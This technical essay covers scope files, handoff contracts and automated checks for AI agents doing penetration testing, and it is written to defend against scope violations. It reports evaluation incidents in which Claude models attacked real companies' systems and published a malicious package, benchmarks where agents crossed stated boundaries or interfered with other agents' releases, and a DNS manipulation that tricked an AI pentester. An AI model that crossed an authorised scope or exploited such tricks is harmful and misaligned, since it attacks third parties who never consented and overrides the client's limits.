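# Scope files and handoff contracts for delegated penetration testing by AI agents

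## What a scope is and how delegated work loses it

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires testers to attack it, doing some of what an intruder would do, and to report the weaknesses they find. The arrangement is called an engagement, and it sets the client (the system's owner), the dates, the targets and the rules. The scope is the part of the engagement that lists the targets and actions the client has authorised, along with the exclusions.

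Some testers are now AI agents, which may work for many hours and pass parts of the job to other agents. The client's restrictions must apply to every agent for the whole job, and two kinds of document help ensure this. A scope file holds the scope as structured data that a program can read. A handoff contract is the set of required fields that accompanies each delegated task, including its scope, limits and stopping conditions.

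The owner's consent separates a test from a break-in. Suppose a tester tries a guessed password on the client's web shop, then uses the same tool to send the identical request to an unrelated company whose server has the neighbouring network address. The client could consent to the first attempt, but nobody consented to the second. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether security agents stay inside a stated scope, describes this line as a matter "of law and contract", because a real flaw that an agent finds on a host outside the scope counts for nothing, and the search for it may have been a crime. A client may also exclude some of its own systems because they are fragile or another department runs them.

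Agreeing on a scope takes some work. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, an essay by a practising security officer, points out that web applications and network services often belong to different teams, with separate budgets and accountability, so the scope tends to follow the organisation chart. The essay repeats a question from another tester's blog about whether an engagement that excludes web applications also excludes a flaw in PHP, a language many of them run on, if the flaw lets an attacker run code on the server. A human tester can call the client to ask, and the essay advises settling beforehand whom to call. An agent working overnight needs someone to have written down that contact and the point at which to stop.

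### Agents, harnesses and subagents

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model an objective, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a proposed tool call, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out.

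The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it reads at each turn. Every tool output adds to that text, so a sentence from the client at the top becomes a smaller share of it. When the text outgrows the window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, and the client's sentence is lost unless the summary includes it.

Long jobs also lead to delegation. An orchestrator divides the work and gives each subagent one part, usually in a fresh context. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this arrangement, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it. Subagents can work in parallel, and their long logs stay out of the orchestrator's context, but the separation also limits what a subagent can see. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checked proofs in which a subagent has no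 access to the orchestrator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files that come with its task. A restriction that the client gave the orchestrator therefore reaches the subagent only when somebody passes it on.

### Reach, permission and assignment

If an engagement's scope is the single line "test the shop, leave billing alone", three facts about the agent affect whether it touches billing.

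| | What it settles | Who sets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which systems the agent's traffic can get to | Whoever configures the network | Shop and billing, which share a network |
| Permission | What those systems let its credentials do | Whoever administers the accounts | The test login opens both |
| Assignment | What the agent has the job of working on | The client, then each handoff | The shop only |

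*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes permission from assignment. In its example, an engineer with access to the live systems restarts another team's service without being asked. No control prevents the restart, but it still counts as an incident. Kanchi writes P for the actions that the harness permits and D for the smaller set that the instructions assign, and counts an action as a violation if it changes something and is in P but not in D. The two sets differ because organisations grant permissions by role and revise them slowly, while assignments go with tasks and can change by the hour. Kanchi concludes that nobody can fit permissions to single tasks in real systems. That seems too sweeping for a test with a few hosts and a fixed end date, but a gap between permissions and assignments is certainly normal.

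In penetration testing, the assignment is no longer a subset of the permissions, because the tester's job inside the shop is to do things that its credentials do not permit. Getting past a login page can be correct work on one server and a violation on another, and network access and account permissions do not distinguish the two cases. The definition of a scope violation therefore has to rest on the assignment alone. A violation is an issued action that the scope does not authorise, whether or not it succeeds.

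### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes a case where the models' access, rather than their assignment, determined which systems they entered. It reports on a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three outside organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where to look.

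Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". It qualified that claim in September, in a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and a seventh run. Anthropic conceded there that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic later replayed the transcript and interrupted it with questions. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that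 its actions were not permitted.

The wording fits Claude Mythos 5 badly. The model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it kept calling its surroundings a simulation, yet separate copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. The third model in the July account, an unreleased research model, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, then recognised a real company and stopped. The July post described this as somewhat encouraging, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

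In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt clearly stating what was in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Replays of the Opus 4.7 transcript lend this some support. With the transcript unedited, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a domain record showing that the business had existed for years, and so was plainly real, left the rate at about 67%. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and an operator's note prohibiting access lowered it to zero. In these replays, the model responded to statements about authorisation but not to evidence of whose system it was. However, these were short replays of a single edited transcript, and with Mythos 5 a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

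Each of the seven runs involved a single agent with no subagents, so the incidents are not evidence about handoffs. They show the situation before any handoff, when nobody has written down a scope to pass on.

### Three ways to lose an exclusion

Now suppose the orchestrator does have the line "test the shop, leave billing alone", and assigns a subagent to test the shop's login page.

The handoff might read, "Find weaknesses in the shop's login and report them." This is clear but omits the exclusion. If the login service also serves billing, the subagent may continue into billing without disobeying anything it has read. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI applications, documents the same kind of omission in software work. Its orchestrator delegates coding through two free-text arguments, one for the task and one for the context. In one build, the orchestrator, running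 on Claude Opus 4.8, left out the name of the data field that held an uploaded contract, a name it needed to pass on, and the finished contract-review program never read the contract. The benchmark distinguishes this "hand-off loss" from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the information, which is closer to what happened at Anthropic, and from cases where the subagent had the information and still erred.

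Facts can also be lost when a subagent reports back. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of web-search agents, a subagent could not open a page because of the site's policy against robots. It did not report the reason, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle. The same could happen if a subagent correctly stops at the edge of billing but returns only "no result".

A data format handles omission better than any other kind of loss. If the handoff contract has a required field for exclusions, the harness can reject any handoff that lacks it before the subagent starts.

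A different handoff might read: "Concentrate on the shop. Billing is sensitive, so take care there." This still mentions billing, but it turns a prohibition into advice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this change in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using synthetic office tasks. One model call identifies a blocker, for instance that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company, and a second writes the handoff. A third receives the handoff without the full policy behind it and chooses an action. In their example, the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, and the last model acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

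The blocker stayed in force in every episode when the handoff carried it over unchanged. After a simulated chain of summaries, it had weakened or disappeared in 97.2% of episodes, and the last model chose the forbidden action in 31.9%. When the summaries had to preserve the record's fields, the blocker weakened or disappeared in 27.8% of episodes, and the last model never chose the forbidden action. The weakened-or-disappeared figures count omissions and softer wording together, so they do not isolate the effect of paraphrasing. The experiment also had the last model treat mere caveats as no obstacle, which probably raised the share of forbidden actions. Nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for penetration testing.

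With fields alone, 27.8% of the records were still damaged, presumably because a model was still rewriting the fields' contents. A format protects against loose paraphrase when the harness copies the exclusion verbatim from the scope file into each handoff, so that no model can rephrase it. Restoring the full record also works, at least in these tasks. When Sun and colleagues inserted it into 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

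Finally, the handoff might read: "Test the shop's login. Send nothing to the billing server." The subagent receives the exclusion intact, but it gets stuck on the shop and tries the billing server anyway. Caldwell and colleagues built thirty tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by crossing a boundary it had been given. In one, the agent must look for a code in a helpdesk ticket without changing who owns any ticket, but it can read the ticket only by reassigning it to itself. Some agents found that route and stopped without taking it. Across all the tasks, eight models broke their scope in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs.

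Kanchi studied what leads an agent to interfere with resources that aren't its own. Two agents prepared separate software releases on one platform, each with a written record of which resources belonged to it. When the harness did not list an action against the other agent's release as an option, none of the three models tested took one, although the tool for it was available throughout. When the action was listed, its payoff was stated and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes. A handoff that mentions in passing that billing accepts the same password and holds the customer records could have a similar effect, though Kanchi did not test that.

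Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere once in 100 episodes. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. Such reasoning gives little protection to a client whose exclusion has no obvious moral basis. "Leave billing alone" may mean only that another department has not signed the contract, and an agent that looks for harm could conclude that a quick, careful look at the billing server would do none.

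A separate program can check each proposed action against the scope file before the action runs. This is useful because no data format can make a model obey, and the program's check does not depend on how the subagent weighs the instruction.

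## Write the scope file

Software can check an action against the scope only if the scope is recorded in fields. Bug-bounty platforms already keep lists of targets in this form. A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems, and the platforms keep a list for each organisation's programme. But the fields mostly help organisations sort and pay for reports, so nobody should copy a list straight into a scope file.

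### HackerOne's structured scope

HackerOne, one of these platforms, stores each target as a record that other software can fetch. Its *Hacker Reference* documents the fields, six of which matter here.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `asset_type` | URL | How to read the identifier |
| `asset_identifier` | `api.example.com` | The target |
| `eligible_for_submission` | true | Whether the programme accepts reports about the target |
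| `eligible_for_bounty` | true | Whether it pays for them |
| `max_severity` | critical | The highest rating a report about the target can receive |
| `instruction` | (empty) | Anything else, in free text |

HackerOne's *Asset Types* includes single domains, wildcards such as `*.vpn.hackerone.net`, network address ranges, phone apps, source code and a catch-all category. The types can overlap. HackerOne advises organisations to enter a host as a domain unless they mean one application on it, but the sample record above lists a bare host name as a URL. Software that reads these records therefore has to handle the same host under either type. HackerOne also does not validate identifiers for source code, hardware or the catch-all category, so organisations can enter anything there.

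Neither eligibility field grants permission to test. According to HackerOne's help page *Defining Scope*, if an organisation turns off eligibility for submission, researchers see a red warning on the report form and cannot file the report. HackerOne tells organisations to use this setting for targets that are out of scope, so a "no" is good reason not to test the target. But the form blocks only the report, after the tester has already sent the requests. Even with a "yes", the instruction or the programme's general policy may forbid the particular test an agent plans. Eligibility for bounty concerns only payment, and an organisation can welcome tests of a system without paying for the results.

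Intigriti, another platform, treats the three questions separately. Its *Community Code of Conduct* asks researchers who accidentally find an out-of-scope flaw to report it, but not to expect payment or knowingly continue testing. An agent that assumed it could test anything it may report would wrongly continue testing in that case.

The `max_severity` field caps the severity rating of a report, since a flaw in a static marketing page, for instance, may never deserve "critical". An agent could also misread `max_severity: low` as a request to attack gently.

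Someone converting a HackerOne list can exclude every asset marked "no" under submission. An asset marked "yes" should become a target only after a person has read the instruction and the policy. The scope file can omit the bounty and severity fields.

### Ghostwriter and bbscope

Ghostwriter, a tool for managing security assessments, is closer to what a penetration test needs. According to SpecterOps's documentation, each scope list has a name, a note, and one host name or address per line. A tester can mark a list as "Disallowed" if nobody should touch its hosts, or as "Requires Caution" if its hosts need a "white glove" approach.

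"Disallowed" converts directly into an exclusion, but "Requires Caution" doesn't, because a program can't check whether an agent was careful. It resembles the handoff that described billing as sensitive and left the subagent to decide what that meant. Before such a mark goes into a scope file, someone should ask the client what caution means in practice. It might be a limit of one request a second, no testing during office hours, or a phone call first, all of which software can check.

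Ghostwriter's marks apply to a whole list rather than to each host, so they may be lost on export. Ghostwriter can save a list as a text file for scanners such as Nmap. If that file contains only the hosts, as the description suggests, a list of forbidden hosts looks exactly like a list of targets. It is safer to keep exclusions in the same file as the targets they limit.

bbscope is a tool for bounty hunters that collects the lists of five platforms and stores them in a common format: the target, its category, a description, whether it is in scope and whether the programme pays. This makes the lists easy to search, but some of the settings drop restrictions or widen the scope. By default bbscope prints in-scope entries only, and without their descriptions. An agent that received this output could learn about `*.example.com` and never hear that `billing.example.com` is off limits. In an optional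 "aggressive" mode, bbscope reduces subdomains to their root domain, so an entry for one host becomes an entry for the whole domain. That may suit someone compiling a list of names to look into, but it is no basis for an attack.

Users can also have a language model tidy messy entries. In bbscope's example, `*.example.com (main site)` becomes `*.example.com`, which is harmless. If the brackets had contained "not billing", the same tidying would have deleted an exclusion. bbscope also keeps the raw entry, so a person can compare the two.

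It also logs every target that a programme adds, removes or changes, and it rejects any update that would remove all of a programme's targets, on the assumption that the download failed. That is sensible for a catalogue, but a running agent that receives such an update should stop, because the client may have withdrawn its consent.

### Restrictions that stay in prose

HackerOne's record has no field for a time window, a permitted method or a request rate. Neither does the record for the whole programme, which has only a free-text policy and a few flags. The time window is probably missing because a bounty usually has no end date. Programmes do set the other limits, but they have to write them as free text. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires anyone testing with AI to obey each programme's rules on automation, request volume and rate. In GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, for example, the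 limit on scanners and automated tools depends on the word "excessive", which software cannot apply without a number.

Other formats have fields for some of this:

| Restriction | Formats with a field for it |
|---|---|
| Request rate | Intigriti, AEGIS |
| Kinds of attack or weakness | AWS, ROE Gate |
| Start and end of the test | ROE Gate |

Intigriti's *Rules of Engagement & Testing requirements* offers organisations set fields for a rate limit on automated tools and for a header that identifies the researcher's traffic. One live Intigriti programme uses them to limit automated tools to 10 requests a second and require a header with the researcher's username. A rule such as "no orders at weekends" still goes into free text. AWS lets customers define an automated penetration test as data, with fields for targets, types of risk to exclude and traffic rules. The definition has no top-level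 field for a start or end time. The rules file for ROE Gate, a program that checks agents' actions against it, has fields for start and end dates and for allowed and denied categories of attack.

Scope files often mix limits that the tool enforces with rules that it passes to the agent as text. AEGIS's *Scope and safety*, the documentation of a small testing tool, shows a file with targets, exclusions and a limit of two requests a second, which the tool enforces. The same file has a field for the bounty programme's rules, which AEGIS copies word for word into the agent's prompt. One sample rule is "No automated scanners on /api/v1". A client who wanted no agent traffic at all on that path could list it as an exclusion instead.

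The prompt in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), from a test on a university's network, follows a similar pattern. It lists twelve address ranges as data, then gives the constraints in two sentences, one against testing any other address and one against publishing the university's data. Even when neatly laid out, a file in a prompt is still only text for a model to read. Whether models obey formal text better than casual text is an empirical question (Caldwell and colleagues wrote their scopes in ordinary language).

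### An audit of 590 programmes

pwnkit is an AI agent for penetration testing, and its *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) estimates how many HackerOne programmes restrict automation. The audit covers the policy text and structured scope of all 590 programmes visible to a logged-in researcher account on 6 May. A script searched the policies for words such as "automated", "scanner" and "fuzz", checked the surrounding text for phrases such as "not allowed" or "encouraged", and sorted the programmes into four groups.

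| Automation in the policy text | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discouraged, or allowed only with caution | 198 | 33.6% |
| Not mentioned | 259 | 43.9% |
| Explicitly permitted | 2 | 0.3% |

If the sorting is roughly right, more than half of the programmes had a restriction on automation that software would miss if it read only the structured scope. The audit also found that 23 of the 292 programmes that pay had no usable target in the structured scope. Seventeen returned an empty list, and six had only entries in the catch-all category. Their real scope was in the policy text. Software that finds an empty list should test nothing, even if the organisation's website advertises rewards.

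pwnkit has a commercial interest in where such agents may work, and it keeps the raw data private as competitive intelligence, so outsiders cannot check how the script sorted the policies. The audit reports no comparison with a human reading. The script also counted rate-limit language as a sign of discouragement, which means that a policy allowing scanners at five requests a second may have landed in the second group. Two is probably too low a figure for programmes that permit automation. The count of 23 is firmer, because any researcher with an account can repeat the query.

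The audit also misdescribes HackerOne's new class of commercial member as one for organisations that run automation. Under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in effect since 11 May, membership depends on acting for a company or being paid by a third party, whether or not automation is involved. pwnkit's warning that a silent policy does not amount to consent is prudent, but HackerOne now "permits and encourages" responsible use of AI tools, including for finding flaws. However, it forbids fully autonomous operation and wants a human expert to confirm each flaw before anyone submits it.

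When the scope doesn't say whether something is allowed, a tester on a paid engagement can ask the client instead of guessing. The answer should then go in the scope file.

### The running example, field by field

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, a paper on enforcing such limits with formal guarantees, start from a short brief for a web test. The agent may test all subdomains of example.com, using GET and HEAD requests only, up to a total of 10,000. It may not touch local files or start processes, and its reports go only to the operator's dashboard. Suppose the client also excludes `billing.example.com` and sets a start and an end. The scope file could look like this:

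```yaml
version: 3
engagement: EX-2026-014
owner: "R. Osei, head of IT security, Example Ltd"
contact: "+44 20 7946 0018, day and night"
valid_from: "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"
valid_until: "2026-11-06T17:00:00Z"
default: refuse
allow:
  hosts: ["*.example.com"]
  methods: [GET, HEAD]
exclude:
  hosts: ["billing.example.com"]
max_requests: 10000
report_to: ["operator-dashboard"]
```

This is YAML, a plain-text format that a client can read before signing. The wildcard needs quotation marks because an asterisk at the start of a value has another meaning in YAML.

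**Hosts.** Here `*.example.com` does not include `example.com` itself, though some people read it that way. A client who wants that host tested should list it separately. The billing exclusion overrides the wildcard, and the file gives no reason for it because it has to hold whether or not an agent finds the reason convincing. The program that reads the file determines what happens when an allowed name leads to another company's server or an allowed page redirects elsewhere.

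**Methods.** GET retrieves a page from a server, and HEAD retrieves only information about the page. Login forms normally use POST, which sends data for the server to process. Because this agent is limited to GET and HEAD, it can look for exposed pages and try unusual values in web addresses, but it cannot submit the login form. In a sample run that David and colleagues describe, the monitor blocks a POST request that carries an attack on the login page, even though the host is in scope. A client whose hosts run several services should also list ports.

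**Number of requests.** The limit covers all agents across the whole engagement. The harness should count the requests that actually go out, because an agent's own tally could miss some, for example when a tool sends a batch. If the client is worried about load, the file also needs a rate limit, because a total does not protect a weak server from a burst. At 10 requests a second, the rate on the Intigriti programme, the agent would use up its 10,000 requests in under 17 minutes of a Monday-to-Friday test. David and colleagues leave per-minute rates and time windows out of their formal core, so a file that followed their contract exactly would lack both.

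**Start and end.** Each time needs its offset from UTC, here the Z for zero. That offset is enough, and a separate time zone field can cause confusion. The sample file in ROE Gate's *Your AI Pentest Agent Has No Rules. Until Now* sets the start at midnight UTC on 15 June but also lists New York as the time zone. Midnight UTC is 8 p.m. on 14 June in New York, so a client there who expected the test to begin on the 15th could see traffic four hours early.

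**Owner and contact.** The owner is the person at the client who may change the scope. The contact is the person who can be reached at any hour, often someone else. A typed name does not prove that the owner approved anything. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes a signed authorisation that identifies the client, the operator, the engagement, the hosts, the highest permitted level of action and the period of validity. Dos Santos's own tool, NeuroSploit, signs with a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a signature could also have produced it. He recommends switching to a private key that only the client holds, with a public key that the harness uses to check signatures.

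The scope file needs a version number because clients change their minds during a test. If every handoff includes that number, the harness can detect a subagent that is still working from version 2 after the client has removed a host in version 3. A hash of the file's contents is more reliable, since people forget to update the number.

**Reports.** The file does not allow the dashboard's host, so the default would apply if an agent tried to send a finding there directly. The entry instead names a destination that the harness recognizes, and the harness delivers the finding. The field governs only declared reports. David and colleagues' contract does not inspect the contents of ordinary requests, so an agent could still leak a finding inside a permitted one.

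**The default** is to refuse anything the file does not list. This covers `example.org`, POST requests and password guessing over a remote-login service, and makes the original ban on local files and processes unnecessary. The file has to state the default because a list of hosts alone does not show whether anything else is allowed. In the pwnkit audit, 56 of the 590 programmes declared an "open scope", which usually means the organisation also accepts reports about systems it has not listed. NeuroSploit, by contrast, limits its list of permitted targets to the engagement's own target by default, so hosts the agent discovers along the way are not automatically permitted.

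Some rules can't be expressed as fields. For example, HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* forbids researchers to exploit a flaw further than is necessary to show its impact. Such rules have to accompany the file as prose. A sensible convention is that the prose may only narrow what the fields allow.

### A file that contradicts itself

The next version came after two people edited the file on the same afternoon. The owner and contact are unchanged and omitted here.

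```yaml
version: 3
engagement: EX-2026-014
valid_from: "2026-11-06T17:00:00Z"
valid_until: "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"
default: refuse
allow:
  hosts: ["*.example.com", "billing.example.com"]
  methods: [GET, HEAD]
exclude:
  hosts: ["billing.example.com"]
max_requests: 10000
max_requests: 50000
report_to: ["operator-dashboard"]
note: "POST is fine on the login page."
```

The billing server is now on both the allowed and excluded lists. The wildcard in the valid file also covered billing, but there the client had clearly made a general rule and an exception. Here one person has deliberately allowed a host that another person excluded. A program could let the exclusion take precedence, which would protect billing but hide the disagreement about what the client agreed to.

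The end date is four days before the start date, so a program that checks the dates will refuse every action. That is safe, but an operator in a hurry may respond by switching off the check. The request limit also appears twice. YAML does not permit duplicate keys, but some software keeps the last value without warning, which would let the agent send 50,000 requests instead of 10,000.

The note is the worst of the four because a program that reads only the defined fields will ignore it, but a model that reads the whole file may act on it. The simplest fix is to reject any file with a field the format does not define.

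Ordinary validation would miss some of these problems. ROE Gate advertises checks on address notation, date formats, required fields and structural completeness, but both dates and both billing entries above are correctly formatted. An address range can also be enormous even when its notation is correct. One example range on HackerOne's page about asset types ends in /3, which taken literally covers an eighth of all IPv6 addresses. This is presumably a typo, but a syntax check would accept it.

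The harness should therefore check for conflicts between entries before the first agent starts, and refuse the whole file if it finds any. It should not ask a model to guess what the client meant. The operator calls the owner, who decides about billing, and the corrected file goes out as version 4.

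## Turn the scope into a rule a program can decide

The scope file allows `*.example.com`, but an agent's request goes to a numerical address, which the pattern doesn't cover. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. The client controls the records for its own names, but a record can point to somebody else's machine, and it can change during the test. A program that checks requests can't work out what the client would have wanted, so it needs a rule for such cases in advance.

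People don't always agree on whether an action is in scope either. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had professional penetration testers label 4,897 tool calls by AI agents as inside or outside the scope a user had stated in ordinary language. The testers' agreement was 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Reading the name

The program has to extract the host name from a web address before checking it against the scope. In `https://shop.example.com@attacker.example/`, everything between the slashes and the @ sign is a user name, and the request goes to `attacker.example`. Numerical addresses can also be written in several ways. For example, `2130706433` is the same address as 127.0.0.1, the machine the agent is running on. Dos Santos lists both tricks among the cases a harness should refuse. The usual defence is to convert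 every address to one standard form before checking it.

The meaning of the asterisk also varies between tools. In the running example, `*.example.com` excludes `example.com` itself. In Anderson's *In-scope or out-of-scope?*, a help page for Intigriti, the asterisk stands for "none, one or more" subdomains, which would include `example.com`. CodeWall's *Scope Configuration*, the documentation of an AI testing agent, gives both readings on the same page. An operator who copies the pattern unchanged from one tool to another could add the client's main website to the scope or remove it.

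### Servers that belong to someone else

Suppose `shop.example.com` has a CNAME record, a DNS alias, that points to a name at a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN is a company that serves many customers' websites from its own machines. The client has agreed to the test, but the CDN may not have. GitHub warns researchers that third parties run some of the sites on subdomains of GitHub.com, and that its promise of legal protection cannot bind those third parties. Intigriti's *How should I scope third-party assets in my bug bounty program?* tells organisations to get a vendor's permission before listing any of the vendor's assets.

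The cautious choice is to refuse every alias that leads outside the client's domain, but then the agent can't test the shop at all if it sits behind a CDN. The alternative is to have someone read the providers' terms and list the providers that allow testing. Cloudflare's *Scans and penetration testing policy*, for example, lets customers test their own registered DNS entries at a reasonable rate. It allows tests of Cloudflare's own sites only under its public bug bounty.

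Even with an approved provider, the program has to check the name and the address together. A CDN can serve many customers from one address, so a rule that checked only the address and port would also allow requests to other customers' sites. If the client's shop and billing sites share a server, that rule would allow requests to both, because only the name in the request distinguishes them. If `invoices.example.com` is an alias for the excluded host `billing.example.com`, it matches the wildcard but none of the exclusions, so the program should compare the exclusions with every name in the chain of aliases.

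Web pages also load scripts and images from other companies' servers, and an agent that can't fetch them may see a broken site. David and colleagues suggest a separate list of dependency hosts with stricter rules, such as allowing only GET and HEAD requests and no credentials. AWS's AI testing service similarly blocks requests at the network level to anything except the target and a list of "accessible URLs". However, a GET request can carry an attack in its URL, so an agent could attack a dependency host without breaking the stricter rules.

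### Private and changing addresses

Organisations reuse the same private addresses, such as those that begin with 10, on their internal networks. If `intranet.example.com` resolves to 10.0.0.5, the agent will reach whichever machine has that address on the network it is running on, which could be the testing firm's own printer. David and colleagues reject private and reserved addresses unless the contract explicitly allows them. As a result, the agent also skips the client's internal systems. Praetorian's *Per-Account DNS Pinning for Unresolvable Hosts* describes how an operator can make such systems reachable in Praetorian's scanner by entering the right address for a host by hand. That is reasonable if the operator got the address from the client.

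Public addresses change too. A DNS answer has a time-to-live, and when it expires the software must look the name up again. *Web Application Weakness Ontology Based on Vulnerability Data* (2022) describes DNS rebinding, an attack that exploits this. An attacker who controls the records for a name changes the address between two lookups, so the next request goes to a machine the attacker chose. A scope check is vulnerable if it looks up the name, approves the address and then passes the name to a web client, because the client looks the name up again. The harness should instead connect to the address that the check approved.

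David and colleagues keep the approved address for a declared interval and then require a new check. A long interval can break the test when a server moves, and in a rented cloud the old address may by then belong to another customer. A short interval helps only if the new check can detect a server that belongs to someone else. Neither rule above would catch a record that points directly to an unrelated company's public address, because it involves no alias or private range. The operator could supply a list of the client's known addresses, or have the agent stop whenever an address changes. Stopping is safer, but cloud services change addresses so often that someone would have to answer many false alarms.

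IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that a researcher, Richard Fan, manipulated DNS records to confuse the ownership check in AWS Security Agent, which then tested websites he did not control. AWS says the service is designed to let a customer who proves ownership of `example.com` test all its subdomains. One wrong ownership result can therefore expose many hosts to unauthorized testing. IANS recommends confirming ownership before every action and stopping the agent if a DNS change or redirect takes it outside the authorized targets.

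A client that owns its network addresses can avoid some of this by listing address ranges instead of names, as the university did in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. But this would leave out anything the client runs on rented servers elsewhere.

### Redirects

A web server can answer a request by telling the client to fetch a different address. PortSwigger, the company behind the testing tool Burp, describes four settings for this in *[MoBP] Flexible redirection*. Each has a cost:

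| Redirects to follow | Cost if the agent starts at `shop.example.com` |
|---|---|
| None | It misses flaws that appear only on the next page |
| Same site only | It can't follow the shop to `login.example.com` |
| In scope only | It misses any client domain that the file doesn't list |
| All | It may send attacks to strangers |

*Audit options*, a page from Burp's manual, explains that some applications copy the values a tester has submitted into a redirect to another company. An agent that followed the redirect would send its attack string to that company. But an agent that followed no redirects would miss real flaws, such as an error page that runs an attacker's script in the visitor's browser. Following redirects "in scope only" is the sensible default, provided the program checks each destination as a new request.

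*ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, is stricter. Its instructions limit the agent to the declared origin (one combination of protocol, host and port) and the paths under it. This suits a benchmark with a single target, but in the running example the client would have to list every subdomain separately.

The scope file should record these choices, in fields that its format defines. For the running example they might be:

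```yaml
ports: [443]
resolution:
  approved_providers: ["*.cdn.example.net"]
  private_addresses: refuse
  recheck_seconds: 300
  redirects: in_scope
```

Some names will still be doubtful. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having a model estimate the probability that a discovered host is in scope, with a person deciding the unclear cases. In its example, the client allows all subdomains except `staging.example.com`, and the agent finds `internal-staging.example.com`, which might score 0.55. An exact comparison would admit this host because its name differs from the excluded one, but the client may well have meant to exclude both. The program could use the score to flag names to ask the client about, but it should not use the score to admit a host that the written rule refuses.

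### The contract in symbols

Once the names have a settled meaning, a program can compile the scope into something it can evaluate. David and colleagues write the result, which they call an alignment contract, as a list of eight parts:

`C = ⟨S, E_allow, E_forbid, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩`

The contract applies to events. An event `e = ⟨σ, p, t, i⟩` is one attempted action with class σ, details p, time t and agent i. The web-testing version has three classes: network requests, file access and program launches. The details of a network request include its destination, port and method. The harness keeps a history, τ, of the events it has admitted.

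| Part | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| `S` | Whether a target is in scope | Hosts under `*.example.com`, after the checks above |
| `E_allow` | Permitted actions | GET and HEAD |
| `E_forbid` | Prohibited actions | File access, starting programs, any request to billing |
| `B` | The limit for each resource | 10,000 requests |
| `D` | Which information may go where | Vulnerability reports to the dashboard |
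| `Res` | The resources to count | Requests |
| `cost` | How much of a resource an event uses | One request each |
| `flows` | The information an event declares it is sending, and the destination | Filled in by the harness |

Billing is an addition to the paper's example. The prohibition can cover it because the details of a network request include the destination.

The program admits an event only if all five of these conditions hold:

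| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | `S(target(e))` | The target is in scope |
| 2. Allowed | `(σ, p) ∈ E_allow` | The contract permits this kind of action |
| 3. Not forbidden | `(σ, p) ∉ E_forbid` | No prohibition covers it |
| 4. Budget | `cost_r(e) + Σ cost_r(e′) ≤ B(r)` for every `r` in `Res`, summing over every `e′` in `τ` | With everything admitted so far, it stays within each limit |
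| 5. Disclosure | `D(c, s)` for every `(c, s)` in `flows(e)` | Each declared piece of information, c, may go to its destination, s |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of penetration-testing agents, gives a simpler rule that checks only whether the target is in the authorised set. That keeps an agent away from unauthorised servers, but it would let the agent submit the login form or send a million requests to the shop, because it doesn't check the other four conditions.

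### Why prohibitions take precedence

A GET request to `billing.example.com` satisfies conditions 1 and 2, since the host matches the wildcard and the method is allowed. It fails condition 3, and failing any one condition is enough to reject the request. A prohibition therefore overrides any permission it overlaps with, regardless of the order of the entries in the file.

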